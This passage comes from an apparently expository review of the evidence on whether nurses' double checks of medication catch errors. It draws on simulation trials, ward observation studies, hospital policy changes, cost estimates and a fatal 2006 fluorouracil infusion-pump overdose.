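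Doctors and nurses also missed different things. Pairs of doctors noticed the allergy more often than pairs of nurses and assistants (75% against 47%), but were less likely to notice the expired bottle (46% against 69%) or to choose the violet syringe that the hospital uses for oral medicines (33% against 77%). This fits Swain and Guttmann's warning about dependence between people with similar training. A doctor and a nurse working together might have caught what the other missed, but no pair in the study combined the two.

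### A trial that enforced independence

If staff rarely carry out an independent double check unprompted, researchers have to require it to find out what it can achieve. Westbrook and her colleagues did so in a trial published in March 2026, which she describes as the first to test whether independence improves error detection. Eighty-two nurses from two paediatric hospitals worked in pairs in 41 two-hour simulations. Every nurse checked some sets of medicines alone and others in an independent double check, where both nurses separately checked the five rights. The researchers randomised the order of the two conditions and the sets that nurses received. The nurses gave 1,160 doses and had 640 chances to detect a planted error.

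| Nurses | Errors found by one nurse | Errors found by an independent pair | Adjusted ratio, pair to single (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 66.3% | 77.7% | 1.11 (1.01 to 1.21) |
| Five or more years' experience | 63.2% | 82.5% | 1.26 (1.11 to 1.44) |
| Under five years' experience | 73.0% | 67.0% | 0.98 (0.86 to 1.11) |

The last column is easy to misread. Pairs found 17% more errors before any adjustment (77.7 / 66.3 = 1.17). After the researchers adjusted for other differences between the checks, this fell to 11%, with a range from almost no benefit to 21% more errors found. This 11% is a separate quantity from the raw difference between 77.7 and 66.3, which is also 11 percentage points.

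The whole benefit came from the experienced nurses. Early-career nurses found slightly fewer errors in pairs, although the difference almost disappeared after adjustment. The difference between the groups is probably real because their ranges meet only at the edges (1.11), although splitting a trial into subgroups can easily produce a false pattern. Some of the difference arises because early-career nurses had less room to improve. Westbrook reports that they were significantly better than experienced nurses when checking alone. The experienced nurses may have fallen into habits that a second person could correct, while recent graduates still worked through the steps they had learned, but the trial did not test that explanation.

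Independent double checks took about 5 minutes longer for each set of medicines (plausible range 2 to 8 minutes). The extra time matters because real errors are much rarer than planted ones. If one set in ten contained an error, pairs checking 100 sets would find about 1.1 more errors than single nurses and take about 8 hours longer, or roughly 7 hours for each extra error. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the medicine, since catching an error in a child's chemotherapy could save her life, but catching one in her paracetamol usually would not.

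### How the trial measured loafing

It is hard to tell from a pair's result whether either nurse made less effort, because the second nurse can only catch errors the first one missed, and those may be the difficult ones. Westbrook and her colleagues therefore looked at the first checker, who does the same task as a nurse working alone but knows a colleague will check after her. If the same nurses find fewer errors as first checkers than they do alone, that knowledge is the most likely reason.

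Nurses found fewer errors when they checked first in a pair than when they checked alone. The difference was largest among early-career nurses, whose detection rate was 26% higher when they checked alone. They found 73.0% of the errors alone, which implies that they found about 58% as first checkers. This contradicts the chemical-plant and image-search experiments by Cymek and her colleagues, in which first inspectors kept up their effort. Unlike Cymek's volunteers, a nurse may know and trust her partner, and an early-career nurse may assume that a more experienced partner will notice whatever she misses. The comparison doesn't show whether these reasons or others, such as nervousness at having a colleague check one's work, explain the result.

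In her May 2026 article, Westbrook writes that nurses in the trial "were 10% less likely to detect deliberately planted errors when working in pairs" than alone. The trial's main result was that pairs detected 11% more. These figures probably measure different things. The 11% is for the pair, which succeeds if either nurse notices the error. The 10% appears in a passage on social loafing, and makes sense as a comparison between a nurse checking first in a pair and the same nurse checking alone. A pair can detect more errors than a single nurse even if each of its members detects fewer than she would alone. For example, if one nurse alone finds 66.3% of errors and a first checker finds 10% fewer, the first checker finds about 60%, and the second nurse raises the pair's total to 77.7%.

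Someone who read only the article could easily conclude that two nurses catch fewer errors than one, although the trial found the opposite overall. The article later reports that experienced nurses improved significantly with independent double checks. Westbrook's case against compulsory double checks is better supported by the time they take and the lack of any gain among early-career nurses than by the 10% figure.

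### How much the second nurse added

A nurse working alone missed 33.7% of the planted errors, and the pairs in the trial missed 22.3%, so the second check caught about a third of the errors that one nurse would miss. If the two nurses' misses were independent, pairs would miss only 11.4% (33.7% of 33.7%). The second check would then catch about two thirds of the first nurse's misses, the same share of errors that a nurse finds alone.

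The handbook's equation for high dependence gives nearly the same result. Under it, the second nurse's miss rate is (1 + 0.337) / 2, or 67%, and the pair's detection rate is 77.5%. Moderate dependence would give 85.5%. So the pairs' results fit high dependence, even though the researchers had made the nurses check separately.

The same calculation is possible for the other trials. If two nurses were independent, the last column of the table would equal the first.

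| Trial | One nurse found | Pair found | Independence predicts | Share of one nurse's misses that the pair recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alsulami | 64% | 88% | 87% | 66% |
| Douglass and colleagues, wrong vial | 54% | 100% | 79% | 100% |
| Douglass and colleagues, wrong dose | 9% | 33% | 17% | 26% |
| Westbrook, all nurses | 66.3% | 77.7% | 88.6% | 34% |
| Westbrook, experienced nurses | 63.2% | 82.5% | 86.5% | 52% |
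| Westbrook, early-career nurses | 73.0% | 67.0% | 92.7% | None |

Experienced nurses' checks were fairly close to independent. Dependence between the checks can't explain the result for early-career nurses, because even a second checker who agreed with everything would leave the pair with the first nurse's 73%. The pair can only fall below that if the first nurse does worse than she would alone, as the loafing comparison suggests, or by chance.

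The estimate of one third uses the raw rates and is much less certain than it looks. If the adjusted ratio of 1.11 is right, pairs would find about 74% of the errors, and the second check would recover only about a fifth of those a single nurse misses. Across the plausible range of that ratio, the second check would recover between 2% and 41% of them. Even 41% is well below the two thirds expected if the checks were independent.

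The calculation also attributes the whole shortfall to the second nurse, although some of it belongs to the first. If the first nurses found about 60% of errors, as the 10% figure implies, they left 40% for the second nurses, who caught nearly half of those. The second nurses' dependence would then lie between the handbook's moderate and high levels. Telling the second nurse less about the first nurse's work would not recover the errors that the first nurse missed by trying less hard.

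Some of the apparent dependence may arise without the nurses influencing each other. Suppose that a fifth of the planted errors were so obscure that nobody noticed them, and that each nurse found 83% of the rest. One nurse would then find 66.3% overall, and two independent nurses would find 77.7%, exactly as in the trial. The real errors are unlikely to divide so neatly, but some are very hard to notice, since only 9% of Douglass's single-checking nurses noticed the wrong dose.

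Unlike many real errors, planted errors are also in the chart or the cabinet before either nurse arrives, so the same error can mislead both nurses. ISMP calls errors with such outside causes "exogenous" and expects double checks to catch fewer of them than of "endogenous" errors, such as one nurse's slip in arithmetic, which a colleague is unlikely to repeat. By that reasoning, Westbrook's trial may understate how well an independent second nurse would catch the first nurse's own slips. Alsulami recorded only five mistakes that the nurses made themselves, four during single checks and one during a double check, too few to show whether this is so.

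Other features of the trial probably made the nurses look better at catching errors than they would be on a ward. They had more than one chance to detect a planted error for every two doses, so a nurse who had found a few would have good reason to suspect the next dose too. On a ward most doses are correct, and a checker who has just signed for a hundred correct doses has less reason to look closely at the next. The researchers also made sure that the checks were independent, but the nurses overwhelmingly told them that independent checks were not feasible on a busy ward and did not reflect how they normally worked.

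## Double checks on hospital wards

Westbrook and her colleagues had already found on real wards that nurses rarely did independent double checks. They watched nurses give 5,140 doses to 1,523 children at a Sydney hospital in 2016 and published the results in 2021. Observing a ward shows how nurses check doses for real patients when researchers don't tell them how to do it. But the checks aren't assigned at random, so the doses that get one may differ from the rest in other ways, such as how rushed the nurse was.

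### How the Sydney researchers counted errors

The hospital required an independent double check for every medicine except those staff considered less risky, such as skin creams, vitamins, inhaled medicines and oral antibiotics. Its policy was more explicit than most that Halligan and colleagues collected in England. The second nurse had to verify the calculation and the dose for the child's weight, among other things, and neither nurse was allowed to tell the other any details of the medicine before or during the check. A flow chart set out each nurse's role.

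Seven observers, all with nursing or pharmacy qualifications, trained for eight weeks and then visited nine wards between 7 am and 10 pm over 22 weeks. More than 95% of the nurses on those wards agreed to take part. On each visit an observer picked one of them at random, followed the nurse, and used a handheld device to record the drug, strength, dose, route, any infusion rate, and how the nurse and a colleague carried out the double check. The observers didn't have the children's medication charts, so they recorded what happened without knowing whether it was right. They stepped in only if they saw a potentially dangerous error.

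A reviewer who didn't know whether anybody had double checked the dose later compared each record with the child's chart, and so couldn't judge checked doses more leniently. All medication administration errors counted except giving a dose at the wrong time. One dose could contain several errors, so a rate of 72 errors per 100 doses doesn't mean that 72 of the 100 doses were wrong.

The observable steps of a double check were comparing the medicine with the chart, checking the amount in the syringe and checking the finished medicine. Observers called the check independent only if the nurses shared no information at any of these steps, and primed if one nurse gave the other a detail. If the nurses left out a step, the check was incomplete, and the researchers grouped it with doses that had no double check.

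| | Double check required | Double check optional |
|---|---|---|
| Doses observed | 3,563 | 1,577 |
| Independent double check | 36 (1.0%) | 7 (0.4%) |
| Primed double check | 3,296 (92.5%) | 409 (25.9%) |
| Incomplete or no double check | 231 (6.5%) | 1,161 (73.6%) |
| Errors per 100 doses, with a double check | 72 | 29 |
| Errors per 100 doses, without one | 71 | 37 |
| Adjusted odds ratio for an error (95% interval) | 0.89 (0.65 to 1.21) | 0.71 (0.54 to 0.95) |

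An odds ratio below 1 means that errors were less likely with a double check. The researchers adjusted it for 13 characteristics of the patients, nurses and circumstances, so it can be slightly below 1 in the first column even though the raw error rates were not lower with double checks. The potential harm from errors followed the same pattern, with no detectable difference where checks were compulsory and slightly less serious errors where nurses chose to check.

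### What 36 independent checks can show

Nurses at the hospital usually involved a second person as required, but almost never followed the rule that this person should work separately. Only 36 of the 3,332 complete double checks in the compulsory group were independent. The researchers pooled these 36 with the primed ones, so their comparison is effectively between primed double checks and single checks.

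Westbrook and her colleagues could not have learned much from the 36 doses alone. At 72 errors per 100 doses, 36 doses would contain about 26 errors. If independent checks prevented a fifth of them, there would be 21, and a difference of five errors could easily arise by chance. So they wrote that the value of independent checks remained unknown. Their 2026 trial was an attempt to measure it in a simulation.

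The evidence on primed checks is stronger but also limited. Only 231 doses in the compulsory group lacked a complete double check, so the odds ratio is imprecise, and a second nurse had still done part of the check for some of those doses. If half of the single-checked doses contained an error, for example, the interval would be consistent with errors in 39% to 55% of the double-checked doses. The study makes a large benefit from primed checks unlikely but doesn't rule out a moderate one. Westbrook's 2026 statement that large studies have "confirmed the absence of any safety benefit" goes further than this result supports.

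Being observed may also have made nurses more careful. The researchers thought this would raise compliance with the policy and make double checks look better than they are, though over five and a half months nurses probably got used to being watched.

### Why optional checks looked better

Errors were less frequent when nurses chose to double check a medicine that did not require it. Most of the difference came from errors in the dose, which occurred 17 times per 100 doses with a double check and 29 times without. Nearly all of these checks were also primed, which suggests that priming does not by itself make a second check worthless.

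One explanation is that nurses use judgement about when to ask. Those with less than two years' experience were more likely to call a colleague for an optional check, perhaps because they were unsure. A colleague who hears "I'm not certain about this dose" has a specific question to answer, and may think harder than one asked for the tenth compulsory signature of the shift. If so, the benefit depends on the nurse's doubt, and hospitals would lose it by making the check compulsory. The true benefit could even be larger than the measured one, since nurses who ask when unsure would tend to pick the doses most likely to be wrong.

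Another explanation is that the check did nothing. Nurses were more likely to ask for one when they were not multitasking and when working after 6 pm. A nurse who has time to find a colleague probably also has time to read the order properly. The researchers adjusted for both circumstances, but not for things the observers couldn't record, such as how conscientious each nurse was. A careful nurse may make fewer errors and also ask for more checks.

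The two explanations push the result in opposite directions, and the study can't separate them. To do so, researchers would have to randomly assign some wards to let nurses decide for themselves, then compare the errors there with those on wards that kept the old rule.

### Wards in Derby and Finland

Alsulami watched nurses on the wards of the children's hospital in Derby before he ran his simulation there. Alsulami, Choonara and Conroy summarised the study in *Adherence of paediatric nurses to double checking process steps during medication administration* (2013) and published it in full in 2014. Over 11 weeks in 2012, he followed nurses as they gave 2,000 doses to 876 patients. Hospital policy required two nurses to check every medicine, and Alsulami recorded whether they did each of up to 15 steps.

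Nurses did 11 of the 15 steps at least 90% of the time, and two nurses were at the bedside for 83% of doses. The step they did least often was calculating the dose separately. They did this for only 591 doses (29.5%), although working out the answer independently matters most at this step.

Derby's 29.5% is about 30 times Sydney's 1%, largely because the two teams counted different things. The Derby team counted a dose if the nurses calculated it separately, even if one had told the other the name of the drug. The Sydney team would have classed that as a primed check. Derby nurses may also have been more independent, but we can't tell from these two percentages.

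Alsulami saw 128 errors, or 6.4 per 100 doses. The difference from Sydney's rate of 72 probably also comes mostly from definitions and methods. In Sydney, departures from the manufacturer's instructions counted as errors, and a separate reviewer went through every dose afterwards. Researchers can compare error rates with and without a double check within one study, but comparing rates between two studies reveals little about which hospital is safer.

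Because Derby's policy covered every medicine, the study has no single-checked doses for comparison and can't show how many errors the second nurse stopped. It does show which errors got past two people. Of these, 40% were errors of technique, such as injecting an antibiotic over three minutes instead of five, 35% were errors of preparation, such as leaving a syringe of saline unlabelled, and 25% were doses given at the wrong time. If neither nurse knows how slowly to inject a drug, checking independently won't prevent the error. None of the three categories covers wrong drugs or wrong doses. The double checks may have caught those, or such errors may have been too rare to appear in 2,000 doses. Alsulami himself warned the nurses about one potentially serious error before they gave the medicine.

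A 2015 Finnish study by Härkänen and colleagues is the strongest ward evidence in favour of double checks. According to Koyama and colleagues, two observers recorded 1,058 doses given to 122 adults on medical and surgical wards, and the researchers compared these observations with the electronic records. Nurses double checked 81% of the doses, and the odds of an error were less than half as high with a double check as without one (odds ratio 0.44, interval 0.27 to 0.72).

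The Finnish researchers didn't define a double check, so it is unclear whether the nurses worked independently or whether the same nurse sometimes checked twice. About 200 doses had no double check, and if nurses skipped it mainly when they were rushed, the haste may have caused the errors, rather than the missing check. The same problem affects the optional checks in Sydney, where the result was in the same direction. It affects Sydney's compulsory checks less, because nurses skipped so few of them, and those checks showed the smallest difference.

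### What the systematic reviews add

Two systematic reviews covered the research published before the Sydney study. Alsulami and colleagues (2012) found 16 studies, but only three quantified errors. Most of the others asked nurses for their opinions. The 13 studies in Koyama and colleagues' 2020 review measured either errors or how often nurses did the check, and the reviewers rated only three as good.

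The only randomised trial that Alsulami and colleagues found on real wards dates from 1992. It ran for 46 weeks on three Australian wards for elderly patients. One ward changed from two nurses checking doses to one halfway through, another changed from one to two, and the third used two throughout. Across 129,234 doses, researchers recorded 2.12 errors per 1,000 with two nurses and 2.98 with one, a significant difference. They estimated that single checking would save 17.1 hours of nursing time per 1,000 doses. By that estimate, double checking took about 20 extra nursing hours for each recorded error it prevented.

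Koyama and colleagues doubted even this modest benefit. Errors fell on all three wards during the trial, probably in part because staff knew about it, and its researchers relied on charts and voluntary incident reports. They recorded about 3 errors per 1,000 single-checked doses, whereas the Sydney researchers found over 700. The patients, medicines and definitions differed, but a gap that large suggests people who rely on records miss most errors.

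The Cleveland Clinic's insulin trial has a worse problem, because it counted errors differently in its two groups. The researchers searched medical records in the single-check group but relied on nurses' anonymous reports in the double-check group. People report only some of their own mistakes, so double checking would have looked better even if it had no effect. Patients' odds of an insulin error were 28% lower in the double-check group, but the difference was no longer significant once the researchers allowed for the same nurse giving many of the injections (odds ratio 0.85, interval 0.59 to 1.21).

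In a retrospective study from Glasgow, staff at a children's hospital reported 195 errors in 65 months, and 130 of them happened despite a double check. This doesn't mean the checks failed, because if nurses double checked most doses, most errors would follow a double check even if the checks had prevented many others. The study doesn't give the number of doses.

In September 2019 ISMP disputed Koyama and colleagues' finding that there was too little evidence for double checks. In a reply that PSQH republished, ISMP argued that all seven studies comparing error rates had found fewer errors with double checks, and that the review gave hospitals no reason to drop the checks.

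At least two of the seven don't fit that description. In one, an Australian hospital replaced double checks with single checks for medicines such as opioids, chemotherapy and insulin. Koyama and colleagues give four reported errors with double checks and five with single checks, but Alsulami and colleagues and *Medication safety in acute care in Australia*, a review of Australian safety research, give these numbers the other way round. Either way, a difference of one error is too small to be meaningful. In the other study, observers in 12 rural American hospitals counted how many of the mistakes they saw reached a patient. Nine of ten did so with double checks and 16 of 23 with single checks, which goes against ISMP's argument, though the numbers are tiny.

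ISMP had a stronger argument when it pointed out that few of the studies tested the policy it recommends, an independent check for a short list of the most dangerous medicines. More than half covered medicines of all kinds. A review of those studies can cast doubt on double-checking every medicine, but it doesn't settle whether hospitals should double-check intravenous chemotherapy.

### Hospitals that dropped the rule

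Some hospitals have stopped requiring double checks and compared the errors that staff reported before and after.

| Hospital | With compulsory double checks | With single checks |
|---|---|---|
| Acute hospital in Victoria, Australia | 5 errors in 7 months | 4 errors in 7 months |
| Outpatient cancer centre in Singapore | 6 to 8 errors a year | 4 errors a year |
| Children's intensive care unit in Michigan (2021 account) | 1.21% error rate | 0.78% error rate |

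The Singapore centre acted after staff grew concerned that the double check had become a ritual, and after an attempt to make it independent had failed. Chua, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Medication Safety*, set out to provide evidence that single checking was a viable way to reduce errors and that staff preferred it, so they were not neutral. The fall from seven errors a year to four could also easily be due to chance.

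The most detailed account comes from Helen DeVos Children's Hospital in Michigan. *Leveraging Single-Checks to Improve Medication Safety* (Konwinski, Miller and Steenland, 2021) reports that staff there had tried at least four times in five years to get nurses to follow the independent double check. In one attempt they shortened the list of medicines that needed it, which pleased the nurses but did not reduce errors. After a mistake in the intensive care unit in 2019, a specialist in human factors, the study of how people work with equipment and each other, led a new investigation.

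The team found that the software had made double checks a burden. When a nurse scanned a medicine on the list, the computer locked until a colleague signed. Finding that colleague took 7.5 minutes on average, and once took 32. The unit then let nurses check alone and ask a colleague only when they had a question. It kept the old process for chemotherapy, intravenous nutrition and lipids. The change excluded heart patients, whom the hospital treated elsewhere.

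Konwinski and colleagues first reported that errors had fallen by about a third in the year after the change to single checks. Their longer study, *Evaluating independent double checks in the pediatric intensive care unit* (Konwinski, Steenland and Miller, 2024), covered 40 months, 4,417 children and 37,968 doses of the medicines on the list. It found no significant change in reported errors (p = 0.49), deaths or length of stay. Nurses' support for single checking rose from 59% to 94%.

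This is reassuring, but there were few errors. The researchers give a range of 0.02% to 0.08% for reported errors, which must describe the error rate itself, since a range for the difference would have to include zero. That amounts to 8 to 30 errors across 37,968 doses, so few that the rate could have risen by half without the researchers being able to tell the rise from chance. The percentages in the 2021 article are many times higher, so the team evidently calculated them on another basis.

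Deaths and length of stay are also insensitive measures. Koyama and colleagues estimate that roughly 1% to 4% of administration errors cause actual harm, and outcomes for most sick children depend on other things.

Removing the second nurse may also mean that staff report fewer of the errors that occur. When two nurses check a dose, either can notice a mistake later and report it, but if a nurse checking alone overlooks a mistake, there may be nobody to report it. Reported errors could then fall even if actual errors rose. None of the three hospitals had observers recording doses before and after, as the Sydney team did, so none can rule this out.

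### An English programme to stop routine double checks

English researchers are preparing a trial that could avoid most of these problems. *SAM-I Work Package 3 Research Protocol* (Fylan, Lawton and colleagues, June 2026) describes the stage before it, a 12-month feasibility study on six wards in three hospital trusts. SAM-I, the Safe Administration of Medicines Intervention, aims to replace routine double checks with what the researchers call a safe single check.

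On these wards, single checking will become the default. The electronic system will no longer require a second signature, nurses will train to check alone, and managers will promise not to blame them if an error occurs. Newly qualified and temporary nurses can use a "supported single check", in which the nurse prepares and checks the medicine but asks a colleague about one point, such as a difficult calculation. Nurses in Sydney seem to have done something similar when they chose to call someone over. The supported check deliberately gives up independence, in the hope that a colleague who answers a real question is more useful than one who repeats the whole check.

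Research nurses will watch 30 to 90 doses on each ward before the change and the same number afterwards, and compare them with the patients' charts. They will also record how long the checks take, whether urgent medicines arrive late and which nursing tasks staff leave undone. Fylan and colleagues exclude cancer wards, which have their own rules for checking.

The feasibility study has no randomised control group, and the researchers plan no statistical tests. It is meant to prepare for a randomised trial that would test whether single checking is "non-inferior", meaning that any increase in errors over double checking stays within a margin the researchers fix in advance. The usefulness of the result depends on that margin. If 10% of doses contained an error and researchers wanted to rule out an increase of two percentage points, they would need about 3,500 doses in each group by the usual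 formula, and more once they allowed for nurses on the same ward working alike. Ruling out a rise in rare fatal errors would take a far larger trial than anyone is likely to run.

The programme also gives nurses material that emphasises the disadvantages of double checking, and a video in which a senior national figure endorses the change. Persuasion may be necessary, since nurses who distrust single checks could keep double checking out of habit. But staff will have heard a one-sided case for single checking before the trial has tested it.

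### What the checks cost

In Sydney the second nurse spent 6.4 minutes on each double check on average, 7.9 minutes for intravenous medicines and 5.5 for others. The observers timed about 800 checks and did not count the time the first nurse spent looking for a colleague. The hospital gave about 1,800 doses a day, and 69.3% of them needed a double check:

1,800 × 0.693 × 6.4 minutes ≈ 133 hours a day

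The second nurse's part of the check alone took more than 16 eight-hour shifts a day. At 55.21 Australian dollars an hour, that time cost about 2.7 million dollars a year.

Westbrook's 2026 article cites the same study but gives larger numbers: more than 3,000 doses a day, 6 to 9 minutes a check, about 300 nursing hours a day and a yearly cost of around 4.5 million dollars. More doses alone don't account for the difference, because with 3,000 doses a day and the other published figures unchanged, the second nurses would spend 222 hours a day. The published 133 hours is already large and is the safer figure to quote for this hospital.

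The Michigan nurses took 9.7 minutes for a double check and 1.94 minutes for a single one. Konwinski and colleagues estimated that the unit saved about five hours of nursing time a day when half its beds were full. Software caused part of the burden, and may do so elsewhere. Nurses in Sydney were less likely to complete a required double check with electronic charts, where two people had to log in, than with paper ones.

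If the optional checks in Sydney did prevent 8 errors per 100 doses, the second nurses spent between one and one and a half hours for each error prevented. The researchers could not show that the 107 hours spent per 1,000 compulsory checks prevented any errors.

### A short list or no list

ISMP and Westbrook agree more than their titles suggest. ISMP's June 2019 guidance opposed double-checking every dangerous medicine, every child's medicine or every risky task. It recommended double checks for a few medicines, such as intravenous opioids, insulin, heparin and chemotherapy, and only after a hospital has worked out what the check should catch. In its example, a nurse recalculates a cancer patient's body surface area, which doctors use to work out the dose. The prescriber, the software and several pharmacists may already have calculated it, while nobody has checked that the patient is on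 the right day of the treatment cycle.

Westbrook would end compulsory checks and let nurses decide when to ask for one. She argues that while two nurses check a dose, other patients wait for pain relief or antibiotics, and neither nurse is watching for signs that a patient is getting worse. She also argues that nursing has changed since the 1960s. Nurses now have university degrees, and hospitals have electronic charts and barcode scanners that did not exist when double checking began.

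They disagree about whether nurses would do compulsory checks properly if there were only a few. ISMP blames poor checks largely on lack of time, so a shorter list should bring better checks. That is plausible, but the evidence so far is discouraging. The Michigan hospital shortened its list, but its errors did not fall. The Lausanne department in the morphine simulation required independent checks specifically for opioids, and its staff still did very little of the required check.

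*Medical error in neonatal units*, a survey of 89 Italian units, found that units where a second nurse checked the preparation of only high-risk drugs were much more likely to report five or more errors a year than units where a second nurse checked all drugs (odds ratio 6.0). This may not mean that limiting checks to high-risk drugs causes more errors. If fewer checks caused more errors, units with no check at all should have done worst, but they did not differ significantly from units that checked everything. The units that checked only high-risk drugs may simply be better at noticing and reporting their errors.

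For ordinary medicines, Westbrook has the better case, because double checks are certain to take a lot of nurses' time but have no demonstrated benefit, and nurses almost always prime the second checker. For the few medicines that can kill a patient in one wrong dose, the ward studies can't settle the question because they include too few independent checks and too few catastrophic errors. In the 2026 simulation, pairs who worked independently found more errors than single nurses, and for these high-risk medicines even a small gain might justify the time.

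### Barcode scanning as a second check

In many hospitals, the nurse now scans the patient's wristband and the medicine's packet, and software compares both with the electronic order. Unlike a colleague's check, this comparison can't be biased by the nurse saying "this is 5 units of insulin" or by trust in the nurse. ISMP considers scanning more reliable than a manual double check for confirming that the drug, dose and patient are correct.

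The rural American study is the only one in Koyama's review that compares the three methods, and the reviewers rated it poor. Observers watched 6,497 doses in 12 hospitals and counted the errors that staff stopped before they reached the patient:

| Check in use | Errors seen | Stopped before the patient |
|---|---|---|
| Double check | 10 | 1 (10%) |
| Single check | 23 | 7 (30%) |
| Barcode scanning | 12 | 8 (67%) |

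Chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one between scanning and single checks about 7 times in 100. Hospitals with scanners may also differ in other ways, such as having more money or newer pharmacies.

The Michigan results offer more recent, indirect evidence. Nurses there already scanned the medicines on the list, so the unit went from a scan and two nurses to a scan and one nurse. The remaining scan may be why reported errors did not rise, so a hospital without scanners should be slower to copy the change.

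A scanner reads only labels, however, and many errors happen after the nurse has opened the packet. The software can confirm the dose if the pharmacy supplies a tablet or a filled syringe with its own barcode, but if the nurse draws the dose from a bottle, it can confirm only that she has the right bottle. In the example of the 12 kg child, a scan would have matched the wristband and the medicine to the order, but the syringe would still have held 13.1 mL.

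ISMP recommends a manual double check at the bedside for errors that scanning the packet doesn't reveal, such as a wrong infusion pump setting or a line connected to the wrong port. Nurses may not be good at finding these errors either. In White's chemotherapy simulation, even a detailed checklist didn't help them spot a wrongly programmed pump.

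## Why second checkers agree with the first

In 2006, two nurses at a Canadian cancer centre approved the wrong speed on an infusion pump for a 43-year-old woman with advanced cancer. She left the clinic on 31 July with the portable pump, which should have given her the chemotherapy drug fluorouracil over four days. The bag was empty within about four hours. Fluorouracil had no antidote at the time, and she died on 22 August.

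The Alberta Cancer Board published an investigation the following May, according to *Important Findings from an In-depth Analysis of a Medication Incident*, a journal summary of the case. The investigators came from ISMP Canada, the Canadian counterpart of the US institute. Their *Fluorouracil Incident Root Cause Analysis* (2007) reconstructs the error from interviews, documents and a three-day visit to the clinic.

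### A missing division by 24

The bag held 5,250 mg of fluorouracil, with 45.57 mg in each millilitre. The doctor's order gave the total dose for four days, but the pump needed a speed in millilitres an hour, so the nurses had to work it out:

- 5,250 mg ÷ 4 days = 1,312.5 mg a day
- 1,312.5 mg ÷ 24 hours = 54.7 mg an hour
- 54.7 mg ÷ 45.57 mg/mL = 1.2 mL an hour

The first nurse left out the division by 24:

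- 5,250 mg ÷ 4 = 1,312 mg
- 1,312 mg ÷ 45.57 mg/mL = 28.8 mL

The nurse entered the volume for a whole day as the volume for an hour. The nurse was new to the unit and had never given a four-day fluorouracil infusion. Other infusions at the clinic often ran at about that rate, so the number did not look strange.

The pharmacy's label then seemed to confirm it. The label showed the 24-hour rate, 28.8 mL, prominently, followed by the hourly rate, 1.2 mL, in brackets. Anyone who forgot to divide by 24 would get the more prominent number. In the 12 kg child example, the figures agreed because they all came from the first nurse's misreading. Here the matching figure came from another department, which must have made the match more convincing.

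The first nurse asked for a "chemo check", and a colleague came over on the way to another task. The second nurse could not find a calculator, worked out the rate mentally and on a scrap of paper, then confirmed the pump's settings and locked it. Both nurses signed the medication record for 5,250 mg, the correct total. The record did not include the pump's speed because the order did not include it.

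So the second nurse did attempt a calculation. ISMP Canada concluded that the check was not truly independent but did not explain how the calculation went wrong, and the clinic did not require nurses to record their working. If the second nurse also forgot to divide by 24 hours, hiding the pump's screen would not have helped. If the nurse calculated only roughly and then accepted the 28.8 on the screen, hiding it might have saved the patient.

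Either nurse could also have caught the error by estimating how long the bag would last. It held about 130 mL, so at roughly 30 mL an hour it would be empty in a little over 4 hours instead of 96. A nurse can make this estimate without a calculator, even if she already knows her colleague's answer. The pump did not display the duration, and ISMP Canada recommended asking manufacturers to add that feature.

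### Repeating the error on purpose

A specialist in human factors later gave the same model of pump, with a labelled bag of fluorouracil, to nurses at a clinic in Ontario. They had used similar pumps but not this one. In three of five complete runs, the nurse entered wrong data. One set the pump to 28.8 mL an hour instead of 1.2 mL and didn't notice. An assistant playing the second nurse asked her to confirm the rate, and she said it was correct. The assessor then asked whether it made sense for a four-day infusion from a bag of about 130 mL, and she said yes. She was shaken when she learned of the mistake.

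The observers recorded calculations in the other four runs but not in hers. She had read the number off the label, and she did not look at the label again after two direct questions. Whaley and Kelly describe this kind of mindset in nuclear operators. Five runs with an unfamiliar pump can't show how often nurses make this error, but they show that a careful person could repeat it with the same label.

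Three months after the overdose, the investigators visited the cancer centre and watched nurses do another chemotherapy check. The first nurse checked the label's figures with a calculator. The second, called over from about 20 feet away, compared the pump's settings with the label and signed. Neither seemed to read the bright green label that the centre had added after the death to make the hourly rate clear.

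The centre had also begun keeping patients at the clinic for an hour after the pump started so that a nurse could recheck the order and settings. The recheck would not prevent a wrong setting, but at 28.8 mL an hour a patient would have received one day's dose by then, and the nurse could have stopped the pump before it delivered the other three days' doses.

### Errors that leave no report

A pharmacist reviewing the patient's order in the clinic had already calculated the wrong volume of fluorouracil for the bag. When a pharmacy technician entered the order into the computer, it calculated the volume itself, and the technician noticed that the two figures differed. The pharmacy corrected the error before anyone gave the drug.

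The investigators learned about this slip only because the patient later died from a different one. The centre had no well-developed system for reporting near misses, and hospitals in general record errors that reached patients far more reliably than errors that checks caught. If a hospital has 100 reports of errors that got past a double check, its nurses may have caught another 10 or another 1,000.

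Error reports often contain little about the failed checks. In *Double checking medicines* (2008), Armitage reviewed 991 drug error reports and then interviewed 40 health professionals at a hospital in northern England. Errors had happened despite double checks, but the follow-up did not appear to examine the checking process.

ISMP Canada searched 231 reports on fluorouracil or portable pumps for earlier cases and found eight similar overdoses, seven of them fatal. In the case that the patient survived, staff had set the pump to 48 mL an hour instead of 2, again 24 times too fast. In another, staff entered 83.3, the correct number of milligrams an hour, as millilitres. These cases suggest that the confusion over units was not limited to one nurse or clinic. But the summaries give only the drug, the pump and usually the speed, not whether a second person had checked. *Patient Safety Tip of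 the Week*, from Patient Safety Solutions, describes a later Canadian case in which fluorouracil meant to last seven days ran in over two, but it also omits this.

Investigators also know the outcome when they look for causes. ISMP Canada lists 16 of them for the 2006 overdose, including the unclear label, the complex calculation and the pump's confusing menus. Its reasoning about the label is strong because a nurse repeated the error in the test. It says only that distractions on the busy unit might have played a role. The unit was probably just as busy on many days when the nurses set the pumps correctly.

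### What staff believe about double checks

Interviews and surveys can fill part of the gap, because staff see everyday checks that never lead to an investigation. *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* (Schwappach, Taxis and Pfeiffer, 2018) surveyed all the cancer nurses at three Swiss hospitals that required double checks for chemotherapy, and 274 of 389 replied. The nurses rated statements on a seven-point scale, where the top three points counted as agreement.

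| Statement | Nurses who agreed |
|---|---|
| The extra safety justifies the resources | 92% |
| Ending double checks would considerably increase threats to patients | 80% |
| Two people sometimes make the same mistake in a double check | 45% |
| I often feel distracted when a colleague calls me to a double check | 33% |
| The double check is often superficial routine | 28% |
| The double check gives a false sense of safety | 18% |
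| We make too many checks | 7% |

Many nurses thus believed in double checks while also seeing drawbacks in them. Nurses who saw more drawbacks tended to believe less in double checks, but the link was weak. Belief was about one point lower at the top of the drawbacks scale than at the bottom. Years of experience and seniority made no detectable difference.

One explanation is that nurses remember the errors their colleagues caught, which is evidence that incident reports leave out. They rarely learn about errors that both people missed unless a patient is harmed. This would make double checks seem more effective to nurses than they are, while incident reports make the checks seem less effective.

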